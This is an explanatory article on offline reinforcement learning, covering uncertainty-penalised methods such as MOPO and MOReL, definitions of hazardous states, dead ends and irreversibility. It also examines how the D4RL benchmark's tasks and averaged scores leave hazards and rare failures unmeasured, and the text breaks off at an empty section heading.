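# Offline reinforcement learning benchmarks that lack hazardous states

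## How offline reinforcement learning uses uncertainty penalties

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system on a fixed record of past behaviour, with no further trial and error. A hospital may hold years of treatment histories, and a car maker millions of logged miles, but nobody would want a half-trained system to experiment in either setting. The record doesn't show what every action would lead to, so a common approach is to penalise actions whose outcomes the learner is unsure of. Researchers mostly judge such methods by their average score on simulated tasks. Whether a high score is evidence that the penalty keeps an agent out of danger depends on how the penalty works.

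At each step of reinforcement learning, an agent is in a *state* (for a walking robot, its joint angles and speeds), takes an *action* (the torque at each motor), receives a numerical *reward*, and moves to a new state. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, sometimes with randomness. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most methods multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

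In online reinforcement learning, the agent gathers its own experience. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline case as one where the algorithm receives a fixed set of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and has to produce the best policy it can from those alone. This set is the *offline dataset*. The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced it, which may be physicians, a hand-written controller, a half-trained agent, or a mixture. The states and actions that the dataset covers make up its *support*, and anything outside is *unseen*, or *out of distribution*. Two readings from a robot's sensors almost never match exactly, so in practice support includes states and actions that are close to those in the data.

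### Why estimates for unseen actions go wrong

Most methods learn a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For each transition in the dataset, the learner moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the current policy would take there. It then adjusts the policy towards actions with higher Q. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out a problem with using a′ in the target. The updates correct Q only at state-action pairs in the dataset, but the target may use a pair whose Q value has never been corrected.

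For example, suppose five actions are possible in s′. The dataset contains one of them, whose value the learner correctly estimates as 6. The other four are unseen and truly worth 5 each, but the neural network, which can only generalize from similar data, estimates them as 2, 4, 5 and 9. These estimates are correct on average, but the learner uses the maximum, which is 9. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, it calculates the value one step earlier as 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, when the correct value is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. This inflated value then becomes the target for the step before that, so the error spreads backward through the data. The more unseen actions there are, the more likely it is that at least one is greatly overestimated.

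An online agent would try the action, get a lower reward than it expected and revise its estimate. An offline learner can't try the action. As a result, according to Sims and colleagues, its Q-values often climb without limit while the policy's actual performance collapses. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) reports that standard stabilising methods from online learning, such as slowly updated copies of the network, reduce the overestimation only slightly.

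The underlying problem is called *distribution shift*: the learner fits a function on one distribution of inputs and then relies on it under another. It affects states as well as actions. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a learner whose dataset includes the optimal action for each state. If the learner still errs with probability ε on states like those, the best possible bound on its mistakes over an episode of H steps grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the error rate no longer holds and the learner makes more mistakes. If it could gather labels in the states it reaches itself, the bound would grow only as Hε. For 100 steps and ε = 0.001, the two bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1, ignoring constants.

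### Two routes to pessimism

Offline reinforcement learning methods commonly use *pessimism*, which means assigning low value to states and actions that the data cover poorly. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) explains that an offline learner has to guard against gaps in coverage because it inherits its coverage from the behaviour policy and cannot improve it. Pessimism does not fill those gaps, and if the data lack what a better policy would need, no method can reliably find that policy without extra assumptions.

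Model-free methods apply pessimism directly to the policy or the value function. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the main variants. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) generates candidate actions that resemble the logged ones and picks the one with the highest Q, so the action whose value was guessed at 9 in the example should never be a candidate. TD3+BC trains the policy to maximize Q but penalizes the squared distance between its action and the logged one. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the choice of action unconstrained and instead lowers Q on a broad sample of actions and raises it on the actions in the dataset. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids evaluating unseen actions by learning values only from actions in the dataset.

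Model-based methods first learn a *dynamics model*, a network that predicts the next state and usually the reward from the current state and action. They then use this model in place of the real environment to generate synthetic sequences called *rollouts*. A rollout typically starts from a state in the dataset. The current policy chooses an action, the model predicts the outcome, and the process repeats, usually for a few steps. Rollouts let the policy try behaviour that the dataset lacks. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) considers this necessary because logged behaviour is usually mediocre and may come from a different task.

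A dynamics model is least accurate far from its data, and a policy trained to earn a high return inside the model will drift towards errors that inflate that return. This is another form of the maximisation problem, and *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses its established name, model exploitation. Preventing it requires an estimate of where the model is unreliable. This usually comes from an ensemble of several networks, trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks should converge on similar predictions where data are plentiful, but nothing in training forces them to agree where there are no data. The spread among their predictions is called *ensemble disagreement*.

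### MOPO: a charge for uncertainty

MOPO, short for model-based offline policy optimization, changes one thing in the model-based recipe. It replaces the reward r in every synthetic step with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u is an estimate of the model's uncertainty about that step and λ, the *penalty coefficient*, sets how heavily it counts. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the penalised rewards.

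Yu and colleagues derive the formula from a lower bound on the true return. A policy's return in the model differs from its true return by the accumulated effect of wrong predictions, each weighted by how much the wrong next state changes the expected future return. Suppose u is at least as large as the model's true error at every state and action, and λ is large enough to convert that error into lost return. Then the penalised return in the model cannot exceed the true return, so maximising it maximises a lower bound on the true return. The resulting policy's true return is at least that of any other policy minus 2λ times the total discounted uncertainty that the other policy accumulates in the model. For the behaviour policy, this deduction should be small because the model was trained on that policy's data. So in theory MOPO should do about as well as the behaviour policy or better.

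The theory also gives a value for λ. If rewards never exceed 1 in absolute value, γ is 0.99, and u bounds a standard distance between the predicted and true distributions of next states, then λ is 99. Computing such a u requires knowing the true dynamics, so the practical version of MOPO uses an estimate. Each network in the ensemble predicts a normal distribution, and u is the largest standard deviation among them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they let the user choose λ. On the D4RL benchmark, they use values from 0.5 to 5, with rollouts of one or five steps.

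This u is based on predicted standard deviations, each of which is one network's own estimate of how scattered the outcomes are. Bista describes MOPO-style penalties as ensemble disagreement, but disagreement compares the central predictions of different networks. Yu and colleagues also tested a disagreement version, with u as the largest distance between any member's mean prediction and the ensemble average. The two versions scored about the same on two D4RL datasets. The original did somewhat better on two tasks that required behaviour absent from the data, with average returns of 4,017 against 3,577 for a simulated runner rewarded for jumping and 2,531 against 2,256 for a four-legged robot rewarded for running at an angle. This advantage is modest, since the figures are averages of six training runs and the disagreement version's returns varied by several hundred points from run to run.

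Suppose a robot's state is a single number, its speed, and the model is an ensemble of three networks. For a hard push, the networks predict next speeds of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and a reward of 3.0. The largest standard deviation gives u = 0.5, so with λ = 1 the penalised reward is 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. A gentle push, familiar from the data, has a predicted reward of 2.0 and a largest standard deviation of 0.1, which gives a penalised reward of 1.9. If nothing else differs, the policy learns to push hard. With λ = 5, the penalised rewards are 0.5 for the hard push and 1.5 for the gentle one, so the policy learns to push gently. λ therefore sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of uncertainty. Under the disagreement version, u for the hard push is 0.3, the distance between the average prediction of 1.2 and the furthest prediction of 1.5. Neither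 version of u measures how bad the outcome of the push would be.

### MOReL: a boundary around the known

Kidambi and colleagues developed MOReL at the same time, using a hard boundary instead of a graded penalty. A detector classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown. For known pairs, MOReL uses the model's predictions and the ordinary rewards. An unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which no action can leave and where every step earns a fixed negative reward, −κ.

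The detector measures ensemble disagreement, defined here as the largest distance between the predictions of any two members. Kidambi and colleagues use four networks and set the threshold at the mean disagreement across all state-action pairs in the dataset plus β standard deviations, where β is tunable.

Of the three predictions for the hard push, the furthest apart are 1.0 and 1.5, so the disagreement is 0.5. If disagreement over the dataset averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and β is 5, the threshold is 0.10 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.35, and the hard push counts as unknown. The robot collects its reward of 3.0 and enters HALT. With κ = 3 and γ = 0.99, receiving −3 at every step forever is worth −3 / (1 − 0.99) = −300, so the push is worth 3 + 0.99 × (−300) = −294. A policy that maximises return will not choose it if a better action is available. With β = 10, however, the threshold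 rises to 0.60, so the same push counts as known and keeps its full reward.

The code used by Kidambi and colleagues ends a rollout at the first unknown state-action pair and applies one large negative reward, rather than an endless penalty. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, that reward is the lowest reward in the dataset minus 50. Because they plan over 400 or 500 steps, a policy that reaches an unknown pair early also loses whatever it would have earned in the rest of the rollout.

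MOReL has a guarantee much like MOPO's, that a policy's return in the pessimistic model is approximately a lower bound on its return in reality. The proof assumes a detector that marks a state-action pair as known only when the model's error there is certain to be small. In practice, MOReL instead uses a threshold on disagreement, which doesn't ensure that the error is small for the pairs it marks as known.

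The choice between a penalty and a hard boundary matters when the best route crosses unfamiliar states. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in the penalty, because a policy can take a few risky actions and then return to the region that the data cover. MOPO allows this if the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty, whereas MOReL ends the rollout at the first unknown step, whatever lies beyond it.

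Both constructions are still used, sometimes for tasks very different from controlling simulated runners. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trains policies for physical robots on a MOPO-style penalised reward. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) applies MOPO to drug dosing and sets u to the largest standard deviation across the ensemble. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps MOReL's absorbing state but gives it a reward of zero.

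### How a benchmark run goes

A benchmark supplies a dataset for training and a simulator for testing. In the D4RL suite (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a dataset typically holds a million steps. The researcher trains a policy on the dataset, then runs the finished policy in the simulator for a number of episodes and averages the total reward per episode. Researchers usually repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds and rescale the average so that a random policy scores 0 and a reference expert scores 100. Fu and colleagues chose simulators because a real-world log does not show what would have happened after an action that nobody took, and statistical methods for estimating this were not yet reliable enough. The test score counts only the task's ordinary reward, without the uncertainty penalty.

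## What counts as a hazardous state

A *hazardous state* is a state in which serious harm occurs, or from which no sequence of actions can prevent it. Serious harm means death, injury, or damage so severe that no gain on the task would make up for it. In a simulator, where nobody gets hurt, serious harm means an event that represents such harm in the world being simulated. This definition doesn't depend on benchmark scores, so it can be used to judge whether a score reflects danger.

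The definition includes states before the harm because an accident often becomes unavoidable before it happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of an agent that controls only the speed of a car. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. It can stop in time for a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, but if the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, braking can no longer prevent a collision, even though the car hasn't hit anyone yet. The paper calls the collision a *safety violation* and the state that makes it inevitable *irrecoverable*, and both count as hazardous states.

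The engineer only has to list the violations. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) explains that this list and the system's dynamics together determine exactly which states are irrecoverable. If worn brakes manage only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and the pedestrian at 30 metres is now in danger too. Choosing what to list takes judgement and is sometimes difficult. In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) argue that in many real tasks nobody can say in advance which regions are unsafe, because the effects of actions depend on interactions nobody has worked out.

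### Rewards, data, endings and labels

A state's reward does not show whether the state is hazardous. A robot that stands still may earn nothing and harm nobody, while the car 20 metres from the pedestrian may be earning full reward for its speed. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) used records of 47,144 intensive-care stays to train and test two dosing policies. One policy's reward counted only pain, and the other's also counted death up to 30 days after discharge, with ten times the weight. Both policies were associated with lower pain. But the more closely clinicians' doses had matched the pain-only policy, the higher mortality tended to be (a correlation of 0.119). For the other policy, closer matches tended to go with lower mortality (−0.316). The first correlation is weak, and neither proves what would happen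 if doctors followed the policies. Still, a score based on pain alone could not have revealed the difference in mortality.

Designers can write harm into the reward, but then the size of the penalty matters. Thomas and colleagues treat a violation as a permanent state that earns −C at every step. They prove that, in a deterministic environment, the best policy will avoid irrecoverable states as well as violations if

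C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards and H is the longest possible delay between entering an irrecoverable state and the violation. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C has to exceed about 0.11 if the harm arrives within 10 steps, and 1.73 if it can take 100.

An unseen state is one missing from the dataset, whether or not it is hazardous. Hospital records contain many deaths, so hazardous states can be seen, and an empty road that no logged car has used may be safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that has to avoid two regions, one of which it never enters in the training data. When the dynamics model predicts a drive into that region, the predicted car suddenly jumps to a safe place. The proposed remedy is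 to treat any prediction whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold as a possible failure, in addition to the failures labelled in the data. The paper describes uncertainty as a proxy for unseen hazards, but this proxy will also flag unfamiliar situations that are harmless.

The end of an episode is an equally ambiguous sign of hazard. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021), a patient's record ends with either death or discharge from intensive care, the worst outcome and the best. Researchers also choose the *termination rule*, the test that ends an episode. Thomas and colleagues kept the usual rule that ends an episode when Hopper falls over. For half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, they added a rule against its head touching the ground. They also removed Hopper's constant bonus for staying up, because it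 would have built the safety objective into the task reward.

A *cost* is a signal, separate from reward, that counts safety violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual formulation, in which a policy counts as safe if its expected total cost stays below a threshold. Such a policy may still occasionally visit states that carry a cost. For tasks where any violation is fatal, Zhang and colleagues prefer a stricter version, in which the cost is 1 on reaching a failure, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. Even in this version, a car too close to a wall to stop has a cost of 0 until it hits the wall. Cost labels can therefore miss hazardous states, and they can also mark states that do no serious harm.

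### Dead ends and irreversible actions

A *dead end* is a state from which failure is certain, whatever the agent does next. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) studied how such states hamper exploration, since an agent may keep acting long after failure has become certain. In planning research, a dead end is a reachable state from which no path leads to the goal, as in *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025). Whether a dead end is hazardous depends on what counts as failure. Every dead end is hazardous if failure means serious harm, but a dead end may only waste time if failure means an unfinished puzzle.

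Irreversibility concerns the way back. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of an action a in state s as

φ(s, a) = the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to s after taking a.

The action is reversible if φ is 1 and irreversible if φ is 0. A version of φ that limits the number of steps can give a very different answer. In one position from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, undoing a push takes at least 17 moves, so the push appears irreversible with a limit of 10 steps but is fully reversible with no limit. *Learning to Undo* (2025) similarly criticizes methods that judge reversibility within a fixed time window.

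An irreversible action does not always lead to a dead end. Grinsztajn and colleagues built a small environment called Turf in which grass turns brown permanently when the agent steps on it, but the agent can still reach its goal. They also point out that irreversibility can be desirable because it can permanently remove a risk.

Being in a dead end does not make every action irreversible. Suppose a robot starts on a platform with no exit, and each step carries a 1% chance that the platform will collapse. The robot can step right and then left, returning to its starting point with probability 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98, even though the platform is certain to collapse eventually. But *entering* a dead end from outside is always irreversible, because if the agent had any chance of getting back to a state where success was possible, failure would not have been certain. A perfect detector of irreversible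 actions would therefore flag every entry into a dead end, along with many harmless actions.

It would also miss some hazards. Thomas and colleagues mention a spike in a patient's blood glucose as one violation, and glucose can return to normal afterwards. *First-Order Dead End Situations for Policy Guidance in Relational Problems* cites an older definition by Moldovan and Abbeel, which bases safety on the probability of returning to the initial state. A dangerous but temporary spike could pass that test, particularly if the recorded state contains only current readings and no record of lasting injury.

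Detecting irreversibility from data is also difficult. Grinsztajn and colleagues train a classifier to guess which of two observations came first, assuming that events that always occur in one order are probably hard to undo. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) argue that this fails when an object is lying out of reach on the floor. Successive observations are identical, so the classifier can't tell which came first and can't distinguish a harmless pause from an irreversible state.

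### Four hard cases

When the simulated Hopper falls, the simulator ends the episode and starts the next one with the robot upright. Nothing breaks, and the only loss is the reward the robot would have earned in the remaining steps. The fall is therefore a hazardous state only if we take it to represent something like a wrecked machine.

Resets make that second reading easy to overlook. If each step carries a 0.1% risk of a permanent trap, an agent has about an 18% chance of falling into one during a 200-step episode, but it is reset when the episode ends. Over 10,000 steps without a reset, the chance is 99.995%. Shaik and Venkataraman compared agents with and without resets on a four-legged robot whose leg joints lock permanently when its motors wear out, leaving it unable to stand up after a fall. As they made the damage more severe, agents without resets became trapped more often, while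 agents with regular resets avoided this because each episode ended before the joints failed.

A simulated car might drive through a marked hazard zone, collect a cost of 1 for each step inside, and carry on undamaged. That zone contains no hazardous state unless the cost stands for serious harm, such as hitting a person. Location alone may not determine whether a state is hazardous, because speed is also part of the state. One of Shaik and Venkataraman's tasks has a region that pulls the agent inward with more force than the agent's motors can produce, so a slow agent never gets out. One planning method eventually learned to cross the region at high speed, and its final policy was never caught.

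A patient whom no treatment can save is in a hazardous state, even while still alive and being treated. To find such patients in the records of 19,611 people with sepsis, Fatemi and colleagues trained a value function with a reward of −1 for death, 0 for everything else, and no discount. In theory, a treatment with a value of −0.25 leaves the patient with at least a 25% chance of dying, even if every later decision is the best possible. In a true dead end, every treatment has a value of −1. Because estimates from limited data are imprecise, the researchers raised a red flag when the median value across treatments reached −0.25 and a second function, which estimates the chance of recovery, reached a similar threshold. By this test, 2.7% of the patients who died had entered a dead end up to 48 hours before the recorded death, with a false positive rate of 0.2%.

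The threshold of −0.25 is far from −1, so a red flag indicates high risk but does not prove that the patient could not have been saved. Fatemi and colleagues also warn against reading the flags as exact dead ends. Killian and colleagues later estimated the whole distribution of outcomes and based their warnings on its worst part. Their warnings came 10 hours earlier on average, which matters because a patient can be saved only before reaching a dead end.

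Finally, a robot can be stuck but undamaged. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) describe a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and can't reach it again. *TW-CRL* (2025) uses the term "trap state" for a state like this, from which the agent can't reach the goal whatever it does. The state is irreversible without help, though a person could put the object back in seconds. It is not hazardous, because nothing has suffered serious harm, but a robot stuck on a railway crossing would be in a hazardous state. Shaik and Venkataraman count both kinds of trap as catastrophic failure, so their figures measure permanence more than harm.

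### Four meanings of "this benchmark lacks hazards"

People who say that a benchmark lacks hazards can mean four different things, which a robot that carries parcels around a warehouse can illustrate.

One possibility is a *hazard-free environment*, such as a simulated warehouse with a flat floor and padded walls. A reckless policy and a careful one may deliver different numbers of parcels there, but neither can do serious harm.

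Alternatively, the environment has a *held-out hazard*, which is one that never appears in the dataset. Suppose the warehouse has an open stairwell at its north end, but the logs come from a month when the robot worked only in the southern aisles. From the logs alone, the learner can infer only that the north end is unfamiliar. Whether the hazard affects the result depends on where the test deliveries are. If they are all in the south too, the robot may never come near the stairs.

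A hazard is *disclosed* when the dataset includes visits to the danger and the designers tell the learner where it is. The warehouse logs might include 300 falls down the stairwell, each with a cost of 1. This benchmark contains a hazard, but not one that the learner has to recognise for itself. Disclosure is common in research on safe reinforcement learning. According to Xie and colleagues, earlier methods assumed that the agent could get a safety label for every state it visited. A good result on such a benchmark is evidence that a method can avoid dangers that are labelled for it.

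The last possibility is an *unscored hazard*, which the robot can encounter during the test, but the score doesn't include the harm. Suppose the score is the average number of parcels delivered per shift. Policy A delivers 100 parcels and never falls. Policy B takes a shortcut along the edge of the stairwell and delivers 112, but in one shift out of 20 it falls down the stairs halfway through, after delivering 56. Its average is 0.95 × 112 + 0.05 × 56 = 109.2, so it scores higher than Policy A despite the falls.

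A benchmark can have several of these gaps, and closing one may leave another open. Adding falls to the warehouse logs doesn't change the ranking of A and B if the score still counts only parcels. Counting the falls would change it, but if the logs also label the stairwell, the test still won't measure whether the robot would be careful around an unlabeled danger.

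## What D4RL's tasks contain and what its score counts

D4RL consists of 42 datasets and their simulators, which range from a ball in a flat maze to a car in a small town. A few tasks include events that would be serious accidents in real life, but the datasets have no cost signal, and an accident affects the score only if it reduces the reward. In terms of the warehouse example, most of D4RL either has no hazards or has hazards that the score leaves out.

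### What the designers wanted to test

Earlier offline benchmarks took most of their data from partly trained reinforcement learning agents. Fu and colleagues thought that this could give a misleading sense of progress, because real logs also come from people and hand-written controllers. They chose tasks and datasets with six properties in mind:

- Narrow data come from a policy that does nearly the same thing every time, as an expert might.
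- Undirected data come from behaviour that had some other purpose. If the logs contain trips from A to B and from B to C, the learner has to join them to get from A to C, which Fu and colleagues call stitching.
- Sparse rewards arrive only at the goal, so the learner has to work out which earlier actions helped.
- Suboptimal data may contain no expert behaviour at all.
- Non-representable behaviour comes from a person or program that the learner's policy can't imitate exactly, for instance because the program remembers which waypoints it has already passed.
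- Realistic tasks use established simulators, in some cases with human demonstrations or models of human behaviour.

Hazard is not on this list. Fu and colleagues also don't include it among the gaps they acknowledge at the end of their paper, where they list randomness in the environment, large action spaces, and fields such as finance and industry as missing. The lack of randomness is relevant to danger, because many real accidents depend on chance events, such as a car hitting a patch of ice or a child running into the road.

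Fu and colleagues nonetheless cited danger as one reason for offline learning when they introduced the benchmark in 2020. Learning from logs removes the danger of experimenting during training, but the finished policy still has to act in the real world.

Fu and colleagues describe their use of simulators as a compromise. They cite a 2017 contest in online advertising as evidence against judging a policy from logs alone. The top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline despite an enormous dataset. Running policies on real systems is hard to standardise, and few laboratories can put an experimental policy in a real car. These reasons justify using simulators but don't explain the absence of hazards, since a researcher can count simulated crashes without hurting anybody.

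### What can go wrong in each family of tasks

The table covers the nine families. The paper by Fu and colleagues gives no termination rules, so "not stated" means not stated in that paper. The entries for the three running robots are based on the simulators' documentation and the number of episodes in each dataset.

| Family | What can go wrong | Does it end the episode? | Can the agent recover? | Do the data show it? |
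|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | The robot flips over | No | Possibly, and it can keep earning reward meanwhile | No flag marks it |
| Hopper | The robot falls | Yes | No, the episode is over | Yes, often |
| Walker2d | The robot falls | Yes | No, the episode is over | Yes, but rarely in expert data |
| Maze2D | The ball hits a wall or takes a wrong turn | Not stated | Yes, by turning round | Nothing harmful to show |
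| AntMaze | The robot gets lost or tips over | Not stated | Yes if lost, perhaps not if on its back | Erratic walking, thorough coverage of the maze |
| Adroit | The hand drops a pen or ball | Not stated | Only if the object stays within reach | Probably, in data from imperfect imitators |
| Kitchen | The arm moves the wrong object | Not stated | Usually, by moving it back | Many demonstrations pursue other goals |
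| CARLA | The car leaves its lane or hits another car | Not stated | From a lane error, yes | Probably rarely, since the drivers avoid cars |
| Flow | Traffic jams or vehicles collide | Not stated | From a jam, yes | Random driving in half the datasets |

HalfCheetah is the clearest case of a task without hazards. According to the *Half Cheetah* documentation page from the Farama Foundation, which now maintains these simulators, an episode never terminates early and lasts 1,000 steps by default. The reward at each step is the robot's forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of its squared motor commands. There are six motors, each with a command between −1 and 1, so the deduction is at most 0.6 per step. The expert agent that D4RL uses as its reference earns about 12 per step. The formula doesn't include posture, so a robot sliding on its back earns as much as an upright one with the same speed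 and motor commands, and a flip lowers the reward only if it slows the robot down. Thomas and colleagues had to add their own rule about the robot's head before they could use the task to study safety.

In Hopper, by contrast, an episode ends as soon as the robot is "unhealthy", which usually means that it has fallen, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation. By default, the robot is unhealthy if its height drops below 0.7 metres or its body leans more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from upright. A fall also ends the episode in Walker2d, which simulates a two-legged robot. Some states in D4RL therefore end the episode, but they are not necessarily all dead ends. A real robot leaning at 12 degrees might still catch itself, but the simulator stops before showing whether it would.

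The data include these falls. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 2,187 episodes in version 2 of Hopper's "medium" dataset, which comes from a partly trained policy. The dataset has about a million steps and no episode can exceed 1,000, so at most 1,000 episodes can have run to the limit. At least 1,187, or more than half, must have ended early. By the same reasoning, the catalogue's figures for Walker2d imply that at least 191 of 1,191 medium episodes ended early. A policy that acts at random falls almost at once. Version 1 of Hopper's random dataset contains 45,265 episodes, averaging about 22 steps each.

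Hopper's expert dataset has 1,028 episodes and Walker2d's has 1,001, so from the counts alone we can be sure of only 28 early endings in the first and one in the second. Fu and colleagues point out that narrow data often lack the mistakes that an algorithm needs to learn from. Their example is a hospital where only very sick patients get a drug. Most of them die, and a naive learner concludes that the drug is lethal, because the records include no equally sick patients who went without it. Similarly, a learner trained on Walker2d's expert data gets many examples of good walking and almost none of falling.

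In Maze2D, a ball has to reach a goal in a two-dimensional maze, and a wrong turn only delays it. AntMaze replaces the ball with a four-legged robot that has eight joints. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so it scores the same whether it ends up on its back or in the wrong corridor. To make sure the tasks were solvable, Fu and colleagues checked that the AntMaze data pass through each corridor several times and that the data for CARLA's town cover each lane several times. This check is sensible for a benchmark of skill, but it is nearly the opposite of keeping a hazard out of the data.

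The Adroit tasks use a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom, which has to hammer a nail, open a door, twirl a pen or move a ball. Letting the ball roll out of reach is irreversible but harmless, like when Xie and colleagues' robot arm pushed an object off the table. Each task comes with 25 human demonstrations, a large set of expert data, and a "cloned" dataset, half of which comes from a policy trained to imitate the demonstrations. That half probably contains many failures, because imitating the human data scored 1.5 or less out of 100 on three of the four tasks in the benchmark's own tests.

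In Kitchen, a robot arm manipulates a microwave, a kettle, cabinets and a light. The score reflects how many of four subtasks the arm completes, not whether it avoids the dangers of a real kitchen. In one of the three datasets, no demonstration completes all four subtasks, so the learner has to assemble the full sequence from parts of different demonstrations.

Only the two driving families, CARLA and Flow, simulate an event that is plainly a serious accident. In CARLA, the agent sees a small colour image from the driver's viewpoint and controls the throttle, steering and brake. Its two tasks are following a lane round a figure of eight and navigating a town. Hand-written controllers produced the data, using simple rules to avoid other cars and stay in lane, so crashes are probably uncommon. One method's average return in the town was about −400, so the reward must include deductions, though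 Fu and colleagues don't itemise them. Any deductions for collisions go into the same total as everything else. The town scores are also too low to distinguish careful driving from reckless driving, since no method scored as much as 2 out of 100.

In Flow, a policy controls automated vehicles to keep traffic moving on a ring road or at a merge. Half of the datasets come from a standard model of human driving and half from vehicles that accelerate at random. The Farama Foundation said in the maintenance notes for D4RL's code that it would not maintain Flow because it "was never really used". The task families in which an accident would most clearly be a hazardous state are therefore a small part of D4RL, and one of them, Flow, has had little influence on research.

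### What the score counts

D4RL's score starts with the total reward in each test episode, with no discount. Researchers average this over episodes and rescale it:

normalised score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

The random return is the average return over 100 episodes of an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random. The expert return comes from an agent trained online for the three running robots, and from the controller that collected the data for Maze2D and Flow. For Adroit, it comes from a policy that first imitated human demonstrations and then improved through reinforcement learning. For AntMaze, Kitchen and CARLA, it is an estimate of the highest possible score. A score of 100 means that a policy earned as much reward as this reference, whether or not the reference was safe, and policies can score above 100.

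For Hopper, the expert return is 3,234 and the random return is about −20. The robot earns 1 point for every healthy step, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for motor commands. There is no penalty for falling, so a robot that falls loses only the reward for the remaining steps. The table below compares a hypothetical policy that earns reward at the expert's average pace until it falls with a robot that stands still for the whole episode.

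| Hopper's behaviour | Return | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Hops for all 1,000 steps | 3,234 | 100 |
| Hops and falls after 950 steps | 3,073 | 95 |
| Hops and falls after 500 steps | 1,617 | 50 |
| Hops and falls after 400 steps | 1,294 | 40 |
| Stands still for 1,000 steps | about 1,000 | about 31 |

On this scale, falling after 500 steps and falling after 950 differ by 45 points, though the timing would matter little if a fall wrecked the machine. The robot that never falls scores lowest, nine points below one that falls before the halfway mark in every episode. This scoring is reasonable for measuring hopping, and Fu and colleagues never presented it as a measure of safety. Staying upright earns some indirect credit, because a longer episode allows more reward, but the amount depends on how much reward was left to earn.

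### What averaging hides

Suppose one policy scores 90 in every episode, while another scores 100 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth. Both average 90, so D4RL ranks them equally. That may be fair if the zero comes from a slow start or a wrong turn, but few people would consider the policies equally good if it comes from a crash.

Rare failures barely change a policy's average score. A policy that scores 0 in one episode out of 1,000 and 100 in the rest averages 99.9. A hospital or car maker would want to know about that one episode, but the 0.1-point drop is far smaller than the differences researchers normally discuss.

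The margin of error in published results usually shows how much the average score changes between training runs, not how much one policy's scores vary between episodes. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train their method with five random seeds and report the standard deviation across seeds. If every seed produced a policy like the one that fails one time in ten, and each test had 100 episodes, the episode scores would have a standard deviation of 30, but the average of 100 episodes would have a standard deviation of only 30 / √100 = 3. The published entry would be about 90 ± 3. Kim and Oh report 97.4 ± 4.0 on one Walker2d dataset. That margin is not evidence that their policy sometimes fails badly, but it doesn't rule that out.

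Kim and Oh also print in bold every score within 2% of the best for a given dataset, which is a sensible way to avoid overstating small gaps. But a policy that matched the best one in 49 episodes and scored zero in the fiftieth would average 98% of the best score, so its score would also be in bold.

Much of the missing information would be easy to report. D4RL's datasets mark endings such as falls separately from endings at the time limit, and the simulators for Hopper and Walker2d apply the same rule during testing. Researchers could publish the share of test episodes that end in a fall, or the average score of the worst tenth of episodes. That average would be 90 for the steady policy above and 0 for the other. But D4RL's function for calculating the normalised score uses only the total reward, so reporting that score alone leaves these figures out.

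### How researchers use D4RL now

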